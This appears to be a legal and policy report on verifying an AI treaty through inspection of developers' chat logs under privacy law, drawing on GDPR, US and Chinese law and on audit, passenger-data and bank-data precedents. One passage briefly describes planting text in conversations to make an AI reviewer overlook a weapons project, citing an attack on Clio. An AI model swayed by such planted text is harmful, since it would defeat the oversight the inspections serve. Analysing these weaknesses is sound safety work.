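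Researchers have applied differential privacy to chat logs. *Urania* (2025) presents a system that uses a language model to extract keywords, but its privacy guarantee holds even if the model fails to remove private details. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), researchers used it to study conversations with Nano Banana, Google's image generator, without being able to view them. *SHIP* (2026) argues that cluster summaries and keyword statistics are often too coarse for detailed questions, such as how often two attributes occur together, and offers a differentially private system that releases more structured results.

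None of this protects inspectors from a dishonest developer, who could choose the noise to suit itself instead of drawing it at random, or run the program on a doctored log. Both sides could contribute to the random number used to generate the noise, but inspectors would still need evidence of what the computer did with it.

### Checking work on trusted machines

An inspector who re-runs part of a training run or a sample of replies also needs a computer that both sides trust. It takes in the code, data, checkpoints and prompts, and only has to output whether the results match. The developer needs to be confident that it won't leak the developer's secrets, and the inspectors that it won't report false matches.

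One option is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have examined and then guard together. It need not be very large, since 1,000 of the same chips at 40 per cent utilisation could repeat 1 per cent of the 2 × 10²⁵-operation training run in just under six days. But Scher and Thiergart call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order", and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still counted trusted clusters among the things states had to build. They also wanted better tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

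Confidential computing could help answer inspectors' questions using a company's own chips. The chip shields data and issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. The developer would release the key to its data only if the statement named a program that both sides had approved. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia's AI chips already supported the feature, but they doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues add that states may distrust the chips' suppliers and that insecure chips may need replacing. They think states could probably get around methods based on chips or attached devices until research makes substantial progress.

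Cryptography can reduce how much each side has to trust the other. The short string that the developer hands over before an inspection is called a commitment. A developer that builds the commitment as a tree of hashes can later prove that one record belonged to a log of a million by supplying about 20 other hashes, without revealing any other record. The developer should add a random secret to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

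A commitment proves only that nobody has changed the log since the developer made the commitment. It does not show that the log was complete, so inspectors would still need compute accounting. If a user later has a chat erased under the GDPR, the developer can't produce that record, so the rules would have to distinguish lawful gaps from suspicious ones.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the re-run. It lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. For example, it could show that the declared model produced a particular reply from a secret prompt. Inspectors would then have to trust mathematics and software instead of guarded machines. Producing such proofs for large neural networks has historically taken far more computing than running the networks, so the proofs suit small samples better than whole training runs.

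### Why the analysis still needs a legal ground

When a program reads a conversation, it processes personal data, even if no human sees the text. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation say that producing anonymous information needs a ground under Article 6 of the GDPR and, where the data are sensitive, an exception under Article 9. The developer can presume that its original ground covers the anonymisation only if it is part of the same activity and has the same purpose. Counting chats for treaty inspectors has a different purpose from answering users.

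Legitimate interests would be a more plausible ground for producing totals from the chats than for handing the chats over, because the people concerned would lose less privacy. The EDPB treats immediate anonymisation as a point in a company's favour, especially if the company also deletes the originals immediately, which a developer could not do if it had to keep its logs for inspectors. A random sample of chats would also include sensitive data, so the developer would still need an EU or Irish law allowing it to process that data. If it already had anonymous totals from its own safety work, it could share them without reading the chats again.

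The rules on disclosure and transfer also apply to the result unless it is anonymous too. A statement that all 10,000 replies matched the declared model reveals nothing about any user, but someone would have to check a cluster description against the EDPB's three criteria because it might identify a person or reveal something about them. Differential privacy should help with the criterion on inference, because the EDPB suggests comparing what someone could infer with and without a person's records, although a high ε would weaken that argument.

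The computer's location and operator also matter. If the developer copied prompts to a trusted cluster operated by an international Inspectorate, it would be transferring personal data even if the cluster were in Dublin, and encrypting the prompts would not make them anonymous. The developer could avoid a transfer by running the analysis on a machine it controls in Ireland and releasing only the result. If the analysis covered a hospital's workload on the cloud company's machines, the hospital would have to agree to it unless EU or Irish law required it.

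US law should be easier to satisfy. Under the Stored Communications Act, a count such as 137 out of 10,000 probably does not disclose the contents of anyone's communication, but a detailed description of a small cluster might. In China, a company may need approval to give a foreign official even a yes-or-no answer based on its logs.

### Joint control without access

Inspectors can be responsible for how personal data is processed even if they never see it. Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, had a Facebook page and could get anonymous statistics about its visitors. In case C-210/16, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the company and Facebook were joint controllers of the visitors' data. According to the CJEU's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), the company helped to determine the purposes and means of processing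 by setting parameters such as its target audience. By asking for anonymous statistics, it requested the processing that produced them. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes the judgment's statement that the law does not require every joint controller "to have access to the personal data concerned".

The Court was interpreting the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) take the same position. Under the guidelines, only the controller may decide the purpose of processing and its essential means, which are what data to use, whose data, for how long and who may have access. An Inspectorate that chose the sampling period, wrote the questions and set the minimum cluster size would make several of these decisions. It would have more influence than Wirtschaftsakademie, which had to accept Facebook's terms.

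Joint controllers must each have a legal basis and must agree how to divide their responsibilities, such as informing users. Users can exercise their rights against any of the controllers, so a user could ask the Inspectorate for a copy of chats it had never held. If the Inspectorate were an international organisation, it would probably claim immunity.

The EDPB says that when a law obliges a company to keep or provide data, the company is normally the controller of the processing needed to comply. The law can also name the controller, provided that the body it names is genuinely able to exercise control. If Irish law fixed the permitted questions and made the developer responsible for answering them, the Inspectorate would have a good argument that it was only receiving the results. The argument would be weaker if its inspectors could write new questions on each visit.

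### Results that nobody can explain

Suppose a program searches three million conversations for attempts to design a pathogen. Three contain real attempts, and the program wrongly flags one innocent conversation in every 1,000. It flags about 3,000 conversations, nearly all of them innocent ones from people such as students, doctors and novelists. The inspectors could ask how many of these requested laboratory steps, and how many of those came from accounts that had requested them before. Each question would narrow the group, until the answer described one person and was no longer anonymous.

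A more capable model could review the flagged chats and report only how many still looked dangerous. Scher and Thiergart see potential in AI systems that both sides trust, but think this depends on the technology developing favourably. The attack on Clio worked by planting text that influenced the models reading it, and someone with a real weapons project might use similar text to make the reviewing model overlook it.

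If 12 of the 10,000 re-run replies don't match, the cause could be a faulty chip, a software update or an undeclared model. The inspectors could start by checking the time and server number of each mismatch. Twelve mismatches from one server within an hour would suggest a fault. If the mismatches were spread across servers but all came from one ministry's account, the inspectors would want to know what the ministry had asked.

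Anthropic's outside researchers ran into a milder version of this problem. Nobody could read the conversations behind their results, so it was hard to catch errors caused by a badly worded question. They first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there gave misleading categories for real Claude users. Researchers can publish such results with a warning, but a government accused by an Inspectorate of breaking a treaty would demand to see the evidence.

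The treaty would therefore have to specify which results justify reading individual records, how many records may be read, and who may read them. The developer would still need a legal ground to show anyone the conversations behind the 12 mismatches, but disclosing 12 conversations would be much easier to justify than disclosing 10,000.

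## Viewing records only on site

Twelve mismatched replies are few enough for inspectors to read on a screen at the data centre, under the developer's supervision, without taking copies away. China has agreed to something similar for company audits, and drug regulators read patients' records at clinics. Most data protection laws would still apply if a treaty banned copies, because they cover access as well as copying, and inspectors need access to a conversation to read it.

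Under Article 4 of the GDPR, consulting data and making them available are both forms of processing. The first European test therefore applies unchanged even if inspectors may not copy the records. The developer still needs a ground under Article 6, and an exception under Article 9 for any sensitive data. The second test, on transfers, is harder to apply because it depends partly on where the recipient is.

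### Who is looking at the screen in Ireland

If an inspector logged in from Washington, there would be a transfer, because displaying data on a screen abroad counts as one. There might be no transfer if the inspector flew to Ireland to view the data, because the EDPB requires the recipient of a transfer to be "geographically in a third country" or to be an international organisation.

If the people viewing the records work for an international organisation, showing them a chat in Dublin is a transfer, because they act for the organisation and its location doesn't matter. In practice, the EDPB's guidance settles this point, although a court could disagree.

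It is less certain whether showing records to a non-EU state's officials inside the EU counts as a transfer. Suppose an American official reads the 12 conversations in Ireland. She is in the EU but her authority is in Washington, so the answer depends on which of them is the recipient. Another of the EDPB's examples suggests that it is the authority. In that example, George works for a Polish company and opens its database while on a business trip outside the EU. This is not a transfer, because George is an integral part of his employer and the data have not reached anyone else. By the same logic, the American is part of her authority, so the developer makes the conversations available to the authority when it shows them to her.

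*Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* support this reading. They treat a disclosure made at a foreign authority's direct request as a transfer and interpret Article 48 as covering every way of making data accessible to that authority. But they don't discuss an official who travels to the data. The developer could argue that the transfer rules protect data that leave the European legal system, and that text on a supervised screen in Dublin never leaves it. A court would probably reject this argument, since the official came to Dublin to report to her government.

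Winning the argument that on-site viewing is not a transfer might not help the developer much. The EDPB expects companies to consider the risk of disproportionate access by foreign governments even where no transfer takes place, and accepts that this risk can make an operation unlawful. It was writing about employees who take data abroad, but a rival government's official viewing records on site presents much the same risk.

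In the third case, foreign observers accompany officials of an Irish authority as they inspect the records. The developer's disclosure to the Irish officials is not a transfer. If the observers can also read the screen, they are probably in the same position as the American official, and the exporter needs a ground for the transfer. The Irish authority would be the exporter if it controlled the screen. It could not avoid the problem by describing the chats aloud instead of showing them, because the CJEU held in 2024, in a Finnish case about criminal records, that disclosing personal data from a file orally is also processing.

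Observers could instead watch the procedure without seeing the text. They would check that the computer drew the sample at random and that the Irish officials opened the right records, then hear the result. EU-appointed overseers at the US Treasury have a comparable role when American officials search European payment data. But a government that distrusts Ireland would have to accept Irish officials' account of what the conversations contained.

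| Who reads the records in Ireland | Is it a transfer? | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of an international organisation | Yes | Settled in the EDPB's guidance |
| Officials of a non-EU state | Probably | Inference from the guidance |
| Officials of an Irish authority | No | Settled in the EDPB's guidance |
| Foreign observers who can see the text | Probably | Inference from the guidance |
| Foreign observers who see only the procedure and an anonymous result | No | Follows from the definition of a transfer |

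Even if viewing counts as a transfer, it may be lawful. A single viewing of 12 conversations to explain a specific mismatch would have a fair chance of qualifying for the public interest exception in Article 49.

Customers' non-personal data are also protected from on-site viewing. Article 32 of the Data Act restricts unlawful "access" by foreign governments as well as transfers, so the cloud company could not show a chip designer's simulations to inspectors merely because the inspectors could not take copies.

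### Divulging and providing

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids the providers it covers to "knowingly divulge" the contents of communications, but it does not define "divulge". In ordinary English, people can divulge a secret just by telling it. The US Supreme Court applied this meaning to an older communications statute in 1937, holding that federal agents who recited intercepted telephone calls in court had divulged them. No appeals court appears to have considered whether a supervised viewing divulges contents under the 1986 Act. Still, a developer that showed an inspector a user's chat on a screen would struggle to persuade a judge that it had not divulged the chat's contents.

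The word "knowingly" can protect a company whose data has been stolen, but not a developer that opens a file for an inspector, because the developer knows what it is doing. Congress used the same verb for customer records, so the American member of the team may not look at the list of 400 customers or take it away without a further legal basis.

Other US rules are more explicit about access. HIPAA's definition of disclosure includes providing access to information. The Justice Department's rule on bulk data defines access to include reading and viewing, so if the rule applied to an inspection, it would still apply when inspectors could not make copies. Reading fewer records would at least limit the developer's liability. Under the Stored Communications Act, the minimum damages for wrongly showing 12 users' chats would be $12,000.

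Article 36 of China's Data Security Law and Article 41 of its Personal Information Protection Law do not require data to leave the country to count as provided to a foreign body. A company that showed a chat to an American official in Guizhou would therefore probably need approval from the Chinese authorities if the official counted as law enforcement, although neither law expressly states that showing data counts as providing it.

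It is less clear whether the export rules apply. The Cyberspace Administration's guide to security assessments treats data stored in China as exported if foreign organisations or individuals can query, retrieve or download them. This could cover a foreign ministry's official who views records in the data centre, because the ministry is a foreign organisation wherever its staff are. A 2017 draft of a national standard went further and counted data given to foreign entities inside China as exports, but the draft is not binding. The developer should ask the regulator before the visit and get the answer in writing.

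### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audits

China has already had a long dispute with the United States over whether foreign officials may read confidential files. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit American and foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read work papers, the files in which auditors record how they checked a company's accounts. These files can include employees' names and pay and, at a state-owned company, facts the government considers secret.

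*Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (Lee, 2022) describes years of failed attempts to agree on access. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission ruled that foreign inspectors needed Chinese approval and that Chinese authorities had to lead any visit, unless the inspectors relied on Chinese inspection results. A 2013 memorandum dealt with exchanging information for enforcement but left inspections unresolved. In 2016 the two sides tried a pilot inspection of one audit firm. The Chinese authorities withheld some papers and redacted others because of sensitive information or state secrets, and the PCAOB could not finish the inspection.

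Congress then passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB named 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong that it could not fully inspect, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) estimated that about 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, were at risk of delisting.

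The two governments' regulators reached an agreement on August 26, 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of that date lists three conditions for complete access. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, its inspectors would see complete work papers and could keep information as needed, and they could interview anyone involved in the audits. Lee adds that inspectors would view certain "restricted data" unredacted in private sessions, and could keep them only if they needed them to support their findings. The PCAOB could then pass these data to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can bring enforcement cases.

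Neither side has published the agreement, and they described it differently. The American regulators emphasised free choice and direct access. The Chinese regulator said the papers would pass through Chinese authorities, who would also take part in interviews. The Congressional Research Service noted that China required the PCAOB to work from Hong Kong, and warned that this arguably let China control information and contacts. It added that China's data law restricts transfers from the mainland to Hong Kong.

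The inspections started in September. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of December 15, more than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong over nine weeks. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and reviewed eight audits. The PCAOB deliberately chose large state-owned enterprises and other clients whose files China had previously refused to open. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the inspectors added another audit. They read thousands of pages on site and twice tested the agreement by asking for documents to take away. The Chinese authorities delivered a substantial volume both times.

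The PCAOB reported that nobody had withheld or redacted anything. China's securities regulator gave a slightly different account, saying that the Chinese side had given "proper treatment" to some data, such as personally identifiable information, as the agreement provided (reproduced in Mondo Visione, *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question*, 2022). The accounts can both be true if this meant showing personal details only in the restricted sessions, but outsiders can't check because the agreement is unpublished.

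On December 15, the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was obstructing it, which removed the immediate threat to the companies' listings. The following May it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, so the inspectors had evidently seen enough to criticise the firms' work.

The agreement was still operating in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that he observed inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing while Washington was examining the agreement more closely. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes the trip as the first to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB and reports that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards for inspections in China. The Shanghai inspections also show that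 China can let American inspectors work on the mainland when it wants to.

The audit case gives only limited support to the idea that viewing records on site avoids China's data laws. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the Chinese regulator presented the agreement as a way for companies to give data to foreign agencies, through Chinese authorities, in compliance with those laws. China treated the viewing as something that required its approval, which it gave.

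AI inspectors would also ask for much more personal material than audit inspectors do. Lee reports that in 2022 a Chinese official defended the audit agreement by saying that work papers generally contain no state secrets, individual privacy or "vast user data". An inference log consists largely of user data. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which Lee reads as a likely sign that China put the security of its data ahead of access to American investors. A government that joined an AI treaty might similarly try to keep its most sensitive data centres outside the treaty.

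### The European solution for audit files

The PCAOB also had difficulty getting audit work papers from parts of Europe, partly because of data protection and professional secrecy. EU audit law lets member states send work papers to foreign regulators on several conditions, including that any personal data in them is transferred lawfully. Since 2018, such transfers have had to rely on a ground in Chapter V of the GDPR.

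European regulators chose administrative arrangements under Article 46(3)(b). The EDPB had approved the general approach for financial supervisors in February 2019, in its first opinion on such an arrangement (Ronco and Farmer, 2019). Its *Opinion 05/2021 on the draft Administrative Arrangement* (2021) dealt with a draft that France's audit regulator had submitted to the national data protection authority. The draft covered transfers of personal data that the PCAOB needed to oversee, inspect and investigate the audit firms registered with it. The EDPB observed that other European audit regulators also needed to exchange data with the PCAOB and could use the French draft as a model, but that each would need approval from its own data protection authority.

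China controls where inspectors read the most sensitive data and how they take it away, whereas the French arrangement allows personal data to go to Washington because the PCAOB has accepted conditions on what it does with the data. A European authority exports the data, so an audit firm does not have to judge on its own whether an American inspector's request is lawful.

An AI Inspectorate could combine the two by having an Irish authority open the developer's records on site and making an arrangement with each foreign regulator to cover whatever that regulator's officials read or kept. Congress set up the PCAOB as a non-profit corporation outside the government, yet the EDPB was willing to consider it under a provision reserved for public authorities and bodies, so a specialised Inspectorate would not need to be a ministry to qualify. But each arrangement must give people enforceable rights,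 and some states in an AI treaty may be unable or unwilling to offer them to foreign chatbot users. It is also easier to show that safeguards are adequate for audit files than for AI logs, because audit files mention people mainly in connection with a company's business.

### Patient records in drug trials

Drug regulators read much more intimate files than auditors do. When a company applies to sell a medicine, it reports results from hospitals and clinics in many countries. Inspectors visit some of these sites and compare the reported figures with patients' original records, to check, for example, that a patient existed and had the blood test on the day stated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects both American and foreign sites.

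International standards for clinical trials require the consent form to tell participants, before they join, that regulators may examine their original medical records. The FDA requires a similar warning. A chatbot's terms of service could contain the same warning, but few people read them, whereas a patient usually discusses the consent form with a doctor or nurse. The patient can also decline the trial and still receive ordinary treatment.

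FDA rules require investigators running a drug trial to let the agency's officials copy their records as well as read and verify them. The investigators don't have to divulge patients' names unless an individual's records need closer study, or there is reason to believe that the records do not represent real cases or real results. An AI treaty could include a similar rule that lets inspectors see the 12 conversations without account details and lists the circumstances in which they could ask for more.

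Inspectors of clinical trials need to see less personal data than inspectors of chat logs because they know what to look for. A trial site may have only a few dozen participants, and each record has a predictable place for a date, a dose or a test result. In a chat log, an inspector might have to read three pages about the user's marriage to find the sentence that explains a mismatch.

### Fewer records, but lasting memories

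The main advantage of reading on site is that the Inspectorate never holds a file that someone could steal, subpoena or feed to a re-identification program. The developer can also log which records each inspector opened and for how long. If a conversation later appears in a newspaper, investigators will have a short list of people to question. But the developer could also use the log to see which conversations interested the inspectors, so an independent body might have to keep it until the inspection is over.

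Inspectors who can come back may also accept a smaller first sample. A sample of about 300 conversations gives them a 95 per cent chance of finding an undeclared model that answers one conversation in a hundred. They can stop there if they find nothing suspicious, whereas inspectors limited to one export would have good reason to request everything they might want. Smaller samples make it easier for the developer to show that the disclosure is necessary and proportionate. Supervised viewing also satisfies several safeguards that the EDPB expects, such as secure handling and limits on onward sharing.

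But a large log is too long for people to read in full. If each conversation takes three minutes, one inspector working 40 hours a week would need more than 12 weeks to read 10,000. Looking for very rare misuse would require reading three million, which would take one person over 70 years. Thirty inspectors, the number the PCAOB sent to Hong Kong, could read only about 216,000 in nine weeks of full-time work. Many of the conversations would also be in languages the inspectors didn't know. Reading on site therefore makes sense only after software has picked out the few records that need a human reader.

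A small selection of records is easier to remember. An official from a rival state who reads 12 conversations from one ministry could repeat the important parts that evening. Removing names doesn't prevent this. The island vet's masked prompt would still mention the ferry accident, and an inspector who had handed over her phone at the door could look it up from her hotel. No technical measure can delete what inspectors have learned, but they can promise confidentiality, and the treaty can exclude officials from certain countries or have citizens of neutral states do the reading.

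Inspectors also need evidence, because if they have only their memories of the records, a developer accused of using an undeclared model can deny everything. Notes would help, but detailed notes about a conversation are a partial copy of it, and a developer allowed to censor them would control the evidence against it. The PCAOB avoided this problem because it could keep what it needed. It could also publish deficiencies without naming the audited companies, since investors generally trust its judgement, but a government accused by an Inspectorate with members from rival states would trust it less.

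One compromise is to leave the record under seal at the data centre and let inspectors take away only its number and hash. The developer would have to preserve the record. If a user asked for it to be erased, the GDPR allows the developer to refuse where EU or Irish law requires the record to be kept or where it is needed for a legal claim. If the dispute continued, a tribunal could open the sealed record and check it against the hash. The treaty would also have to specify what happens if the record is missing. Unless its absence counted against the developer, a company that had cheated would be safest destroying the evidence.

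## What a treaty can authorise

Only a treaty could bind every state to accept sealed records, a tribunal with the power to open them, and a penalty for losing them. It could also create the legal duty that a developer needs before showing anyone a conversation. But a government cannot use a treaty to override its own higher law. In the EU, that includes the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and communications in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8.

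A treaty's rank in Europe depends on who signs it. An agreement that the EU concludes takes priority over ordinary EU legislation, including the GDPR. If Ireland signs alone, the GDPR prevails, because a member state cannot use a treaty to exempt itself from EU law. Negotiators would therefore want the EU as a party, but even then the treaty would rank below the Charter, from which the CJEU has derived strict rules on data transfers.

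### The passenger agreement with Canada

Airlines keep a passenger name record for each booking, containing the traveller's name, itinerary, and contact, payment and baggage details. In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement under which airlines would send these records to the Canadian authorities before each flight, to help find terrorists and serious criminals. The European Parliament asked the CJEU whether the agreement was compatible with the Charter. In Opinion 1/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) replied that the EU could not conclude it as drafted. Verfassungsblog's *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (2017) describes this as the Court's first ruling on whether a draft international agreement complied with the Charter.

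The Court nevertheless accepted several points that would help AI inspectors. The judges held, against the Parliament's argument, that a treaty was a "law" capable of limiting people's rights, because the Parliament has to approve such agreements much as it approves legislation. Passengers' consent was therefore unnecessary. The judges also held that public security could justify even serious interference with privacy.

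The Court's most useful finding for random inspections is that Canada could receive every passenger's record without prior suspicion. The data had helped the Canadian authorities arrest 178 of the 28 million people who flew between the EU and Canada in the year to March 2015, or about one in 157,000. The Commission admitted that it had no precise statistics on how much the records contributed, but the Court accepted that the records were useful. It added that exempting some travellers would let dangerous people avoid the check. An Inspectorate could make the same argument against a developer that wanted to exempt some of its servers.

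The comparison is limited because the Court relied heavily on the fact that travellers have to pass border control anyway, and someone asking a chatbot about a rash is not already subject to a similar check.

### What the Court struck down

The agreement listed 19 types of data, and the Court found three of them too vague. One ended in "etc." and another covered "all available contact information". The third was a free-text field for general remarks, which could contain information unrelated to terrorism or crime. This is a problem for AI inspections because prompts are free text, and even a treaty that specifies exactly which conversations inspectors may sample cannot specify what users wrote in them.

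The ruling on sensitive data is the hardest to reconcile with inspecting chats. The Court held that the Charter prohibited sending Canada data about passengers' health, religion, politics or ethnic origin. Such a transfer would need a "precise and particularly solid justification" other than protecting the public from terrorism and serious transnational crime, and the Court found none.

An AI treaty's defenders could answer that the Court was worried about discrimination. Canada might have treated a passenger's religion as a sign of risk, whereas an inspector checking which model wrote a reply has no use for the user's religion. They could also point to the treaty's different aim, such as preventing an engineered pandemic. Either argument might succeed, but the Court did not make an exception for sensitive data transferred by accident, so sending 10,000 complete conversations abroad under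 a treaty would carry a serious legal risk.

If every sensitive chat were removed from the sample, a developer could hide an undeclared model by routing only conversations about illness or religion to it, and a user with a weapons project could escape inspection by mentioning his church in every prompt. It would be safer for a program to check the sensitive chats in Ireland and release only the result.

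The other conditions concern what happens after the data arrive:

- **Automated checks:** the criteria for flagging people must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must review each flag before anyone acts on it.
- **Later use:** once a passenger has entered Canada, officials need new, objective reasons to use the record again. A court or independent body must approve the use first, except in an emergency.
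- **Retention:** Canada must delete the records of departed passengers unless objective evidence suggests that they still present a risk. For those who do, the Court accepted a limit of five years.
- **Onward disclosure:** Canada may pass records to another country only if that country has an equivalent agreement with the EU or an adequacy decision covering the authorities concerned.
- **Notice:** the authorities must tell passengers individually about any later use or disclosure, once this can no longer harm an investigation.
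- **Oversight:** the supervisor must be fully independent. The draft would have allowed a body that might take instructions from a higher authority.

The Court approved the clause on redress, which gave everyone a remedy before a court regardless of nationality or residence.

These conditions fit a staged AI inspection well. A program could compare all 10,000 replies with the declared model, and an independent body would decide whether inspectors could read the 12 that didn't match. The Inspectorate would delete the other 9,988 after the check because, by the Court's reasoning, they would no longer have any connection with the purpose of the inspection.

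### The replacement agreement

The EU and Canada took another seven years to agree on a new text, which they signed on October 4, 2024 (Government of Canada, *Canada and the European Union sign agreement to enhance border security*, 2024). The European Parliament approved it by 521 votes to 90, with 45 abstentions. The Council concluded it on April 14, 2025, but Canada still had to ratify it (Wahl, *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement*, 2025). EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists its entry into force as pending.

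The *Agreement between Canada and the European Union on the transfer and processing* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) follows most of the Court's instructions closely. It drops the words "etc." and "general remarks". Canada may not process sensitive data and must delete any that it receives. It must mask passengers' identities within 30 days, and a court or independent body must approve later uses.

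Some of the new wording is still open to challenge. Canada may share records with a country that lacks an EU agreement if there is a serious and imminent threat and that country promises in writing to protect the data. The Court's condition on onward disclosure had no such exception. The agreement also keeps a field for "Other Supplementary Information", which seems very similar to the free text that the Court rejected.

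Two of the treaty's rules on airline data would be difficult to copy for AI. Airlines must send the records themselves, so Canadian officials cannot log in and search an airline's system. An AI developer could also send its own records, but inspectors would need a way to prove that it had sent the right ones. Canada also may not demand data that airlines don't already collect for reservations. An AI treaty with the same rule could not make a developer keep prompts that it would otherwise delete.

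The preamble states that the agreement is not a precedent for other arrangements, but the EU has since negotiated a passenger data agreement with Norway. The European Parliament approved the Norway agreement by 532 votes to 72, according to its *EU–Norway Agreement on transfer of passenger name record (PNR) data* (2026).

### How the United States obtains European bank data

An arrangement that has operated since 2010 is closer to what AI inspectors would need. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks around the world. To trace terrorists' money after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages stored on its American servers. SWIFT then kept copies of all messages in both Europe and the United States. After it changed its systems at the start of 2010, many messages were stored only in Europe, and the Treasury needed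 Europe's agreement to obtain them.

The European Parliament rejected the first version of the agreement. The two sides signed a revised version on June 28, 2010, and it took effect that August. The *Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010) treats the US Treasury as providing adequate protection as long as it follows the agreement's rules. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) describes how the agreement worked between December 2018 and November 2021.

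Every month the Treasury sends SWIFT a request for certain types of message from certain regions. The request must be as narrow as possible and may not cover messages from the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary euro transfers. Europol, the EU's police agency, receives a copy with the Treasury's reasons. Europol's staff check that the request meets the agreement's conditions, and its data protection officer gives an opinion. SWIFT must release the data once Europol confirms the request, and may not release it before then.

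Europol checked 33 requests in those three years, taking two days on average, and never had to ask for more information. This could mean that the Treasury had learned to write good requests, or that Europol was too easily satisfied. In 2011 Europol's own data protection supervisors had complained that it was approving requests too vague to check properly. Europol also has an interest in approving requests, because it receives almost half of the leads the searches produce. The European Commission insists that Europol keep its checking separate from its police work.

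The Treasury receives data in bulk, but its analysts may search only for people or organisations with a link to terrorism, and the software will not run a search until they have entered the reason. Independent overseers, three employed full time by SWIFT and another appointed by the Commission, check the searches. They can watch searches as they happen, demand more justification and block any search that breaks the rules. The Treasury does not pass on results until the overseers have finished their checks.

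The overseers checked all 29,807 searches in the period. They questioned 697 and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad. They blocked only one search in 260, but this shows that they do use their power. Analysts who know that someone will check their searches probably write narrower ones.

The European Commission also found weaknesses in how the Treasury deleted data. During a move to new storage, the Treasury accidentally kept some raw data beyond the five-year limit. It discovered the mistake in September 2020 and deleted the data a week later. Analysts could never search that copy. A more persistent problem was that messages an analyst had opened for a few seconds and found useless counted as "extracted" data, which the five-year limit does not cover. The reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury ever deleted these messages. The Treasury was working on software to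 fix this.

The Treasury also supplied 132 reports to authorities in other countries. The agreement does not require it to give the reviewers a list of those countries, and they did not receive one. The reviewers examined a random sample of 20 searches and found no violations, but the Treasury withheld some details, which were classified.

Hardly anyone has used the rights the agreement grants. No European had asked the Treasury, through a data protection authority, whether it had respected their rights, and nobody had brought a claim for redress in the United States since 2010. People have little reason to complain if they never learn that an analyst opened their records. Even a person who asks is entitled to learn only whether the Treasury respected her rights, not whether it holds her data.

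An AI treaty could adopt almost all of these arrangements. An Irish or European body would check each request, and overseers from several countries would work alongside the inspectors and could stop a search. But rival states would need to choose the overseers carefully, because one government's appointee could block inspections to protect that country's companies.

The CJEU has never reviewed the agreement, so its survival does not prove that it complies with the Charter. The Treasury keeps data for five years on people with no link to terrorism, which is hard to reconcile with Opinion 1/15. *Opinion 1/15*, an article in the journal *European Papers*, argues that the ruling also requires the EU to renegotiate its passenger data agreements with the United States and Australia. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, the European Parliament called for the bank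 data agreement to be suspended. The Commission kept it in place after the United States gave assurances that it was not collecting the messages by other means.

### The tax agreements and Article 96

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, put European banks in a position much like the one an AI developer would face. It requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans to the US tax authority. Banks that refuse lose 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States. Many European governments signed agreements to spare banks a conflict with domestic privacy laws. Under these agreements, banks report to their national tax office, which forwards the data to the US tax authority.

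Belgium signed its agreement in 2014. One of the people affected was an "accidental American", someone who has US citizenship by birth but has lived almost entirely elsewhere. He and an association of people in the same position complained to Belgium's data protection authority. In May 2023 the authority ruled the transfers unlawful and prohibited them. In its view, the agreement did not define its purposes precisely enough, covered people whether or not anything suggested tax evasion, and lacked the safeguards the GDPR requires.

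The Belgian government argued that Article 96 of the GDPR protected the tax agreement. That article keeps member states' agreements on data transfers in force until they are amended, replaced or revoked, but only if they were concluded before May 24, 2016, and complied with the EU law of the time. The authority held that the agreement failed the second condition, because the EU's previous data protection directive already required a precise purpose and proportionate transfers.

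A Brussels appeal court annulled the ruling in December 2023 because the authority had not given adequate reasons, and sent the case back. In April 2025 the authority again found that the transfers broke the GDPR, but this time it gave the finance ministry a year to make them comply instead of stopping them at once. France's highest administrative court had reached the opposite result on a nearly identical treaty in 2019. It rejected a challenge by accidental Americans and found that the French agreement contained sufficient safeguards.

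Article 96 would not cover an AI inspection treaty, which would miss the article's cutoff date by at least a decade. Adding AI inspections to an older treaty, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, would not solve this. The article protects old agreements only until the parties amend them, and it was never meant to cover a kind of transfer that the original agreement did not contain.

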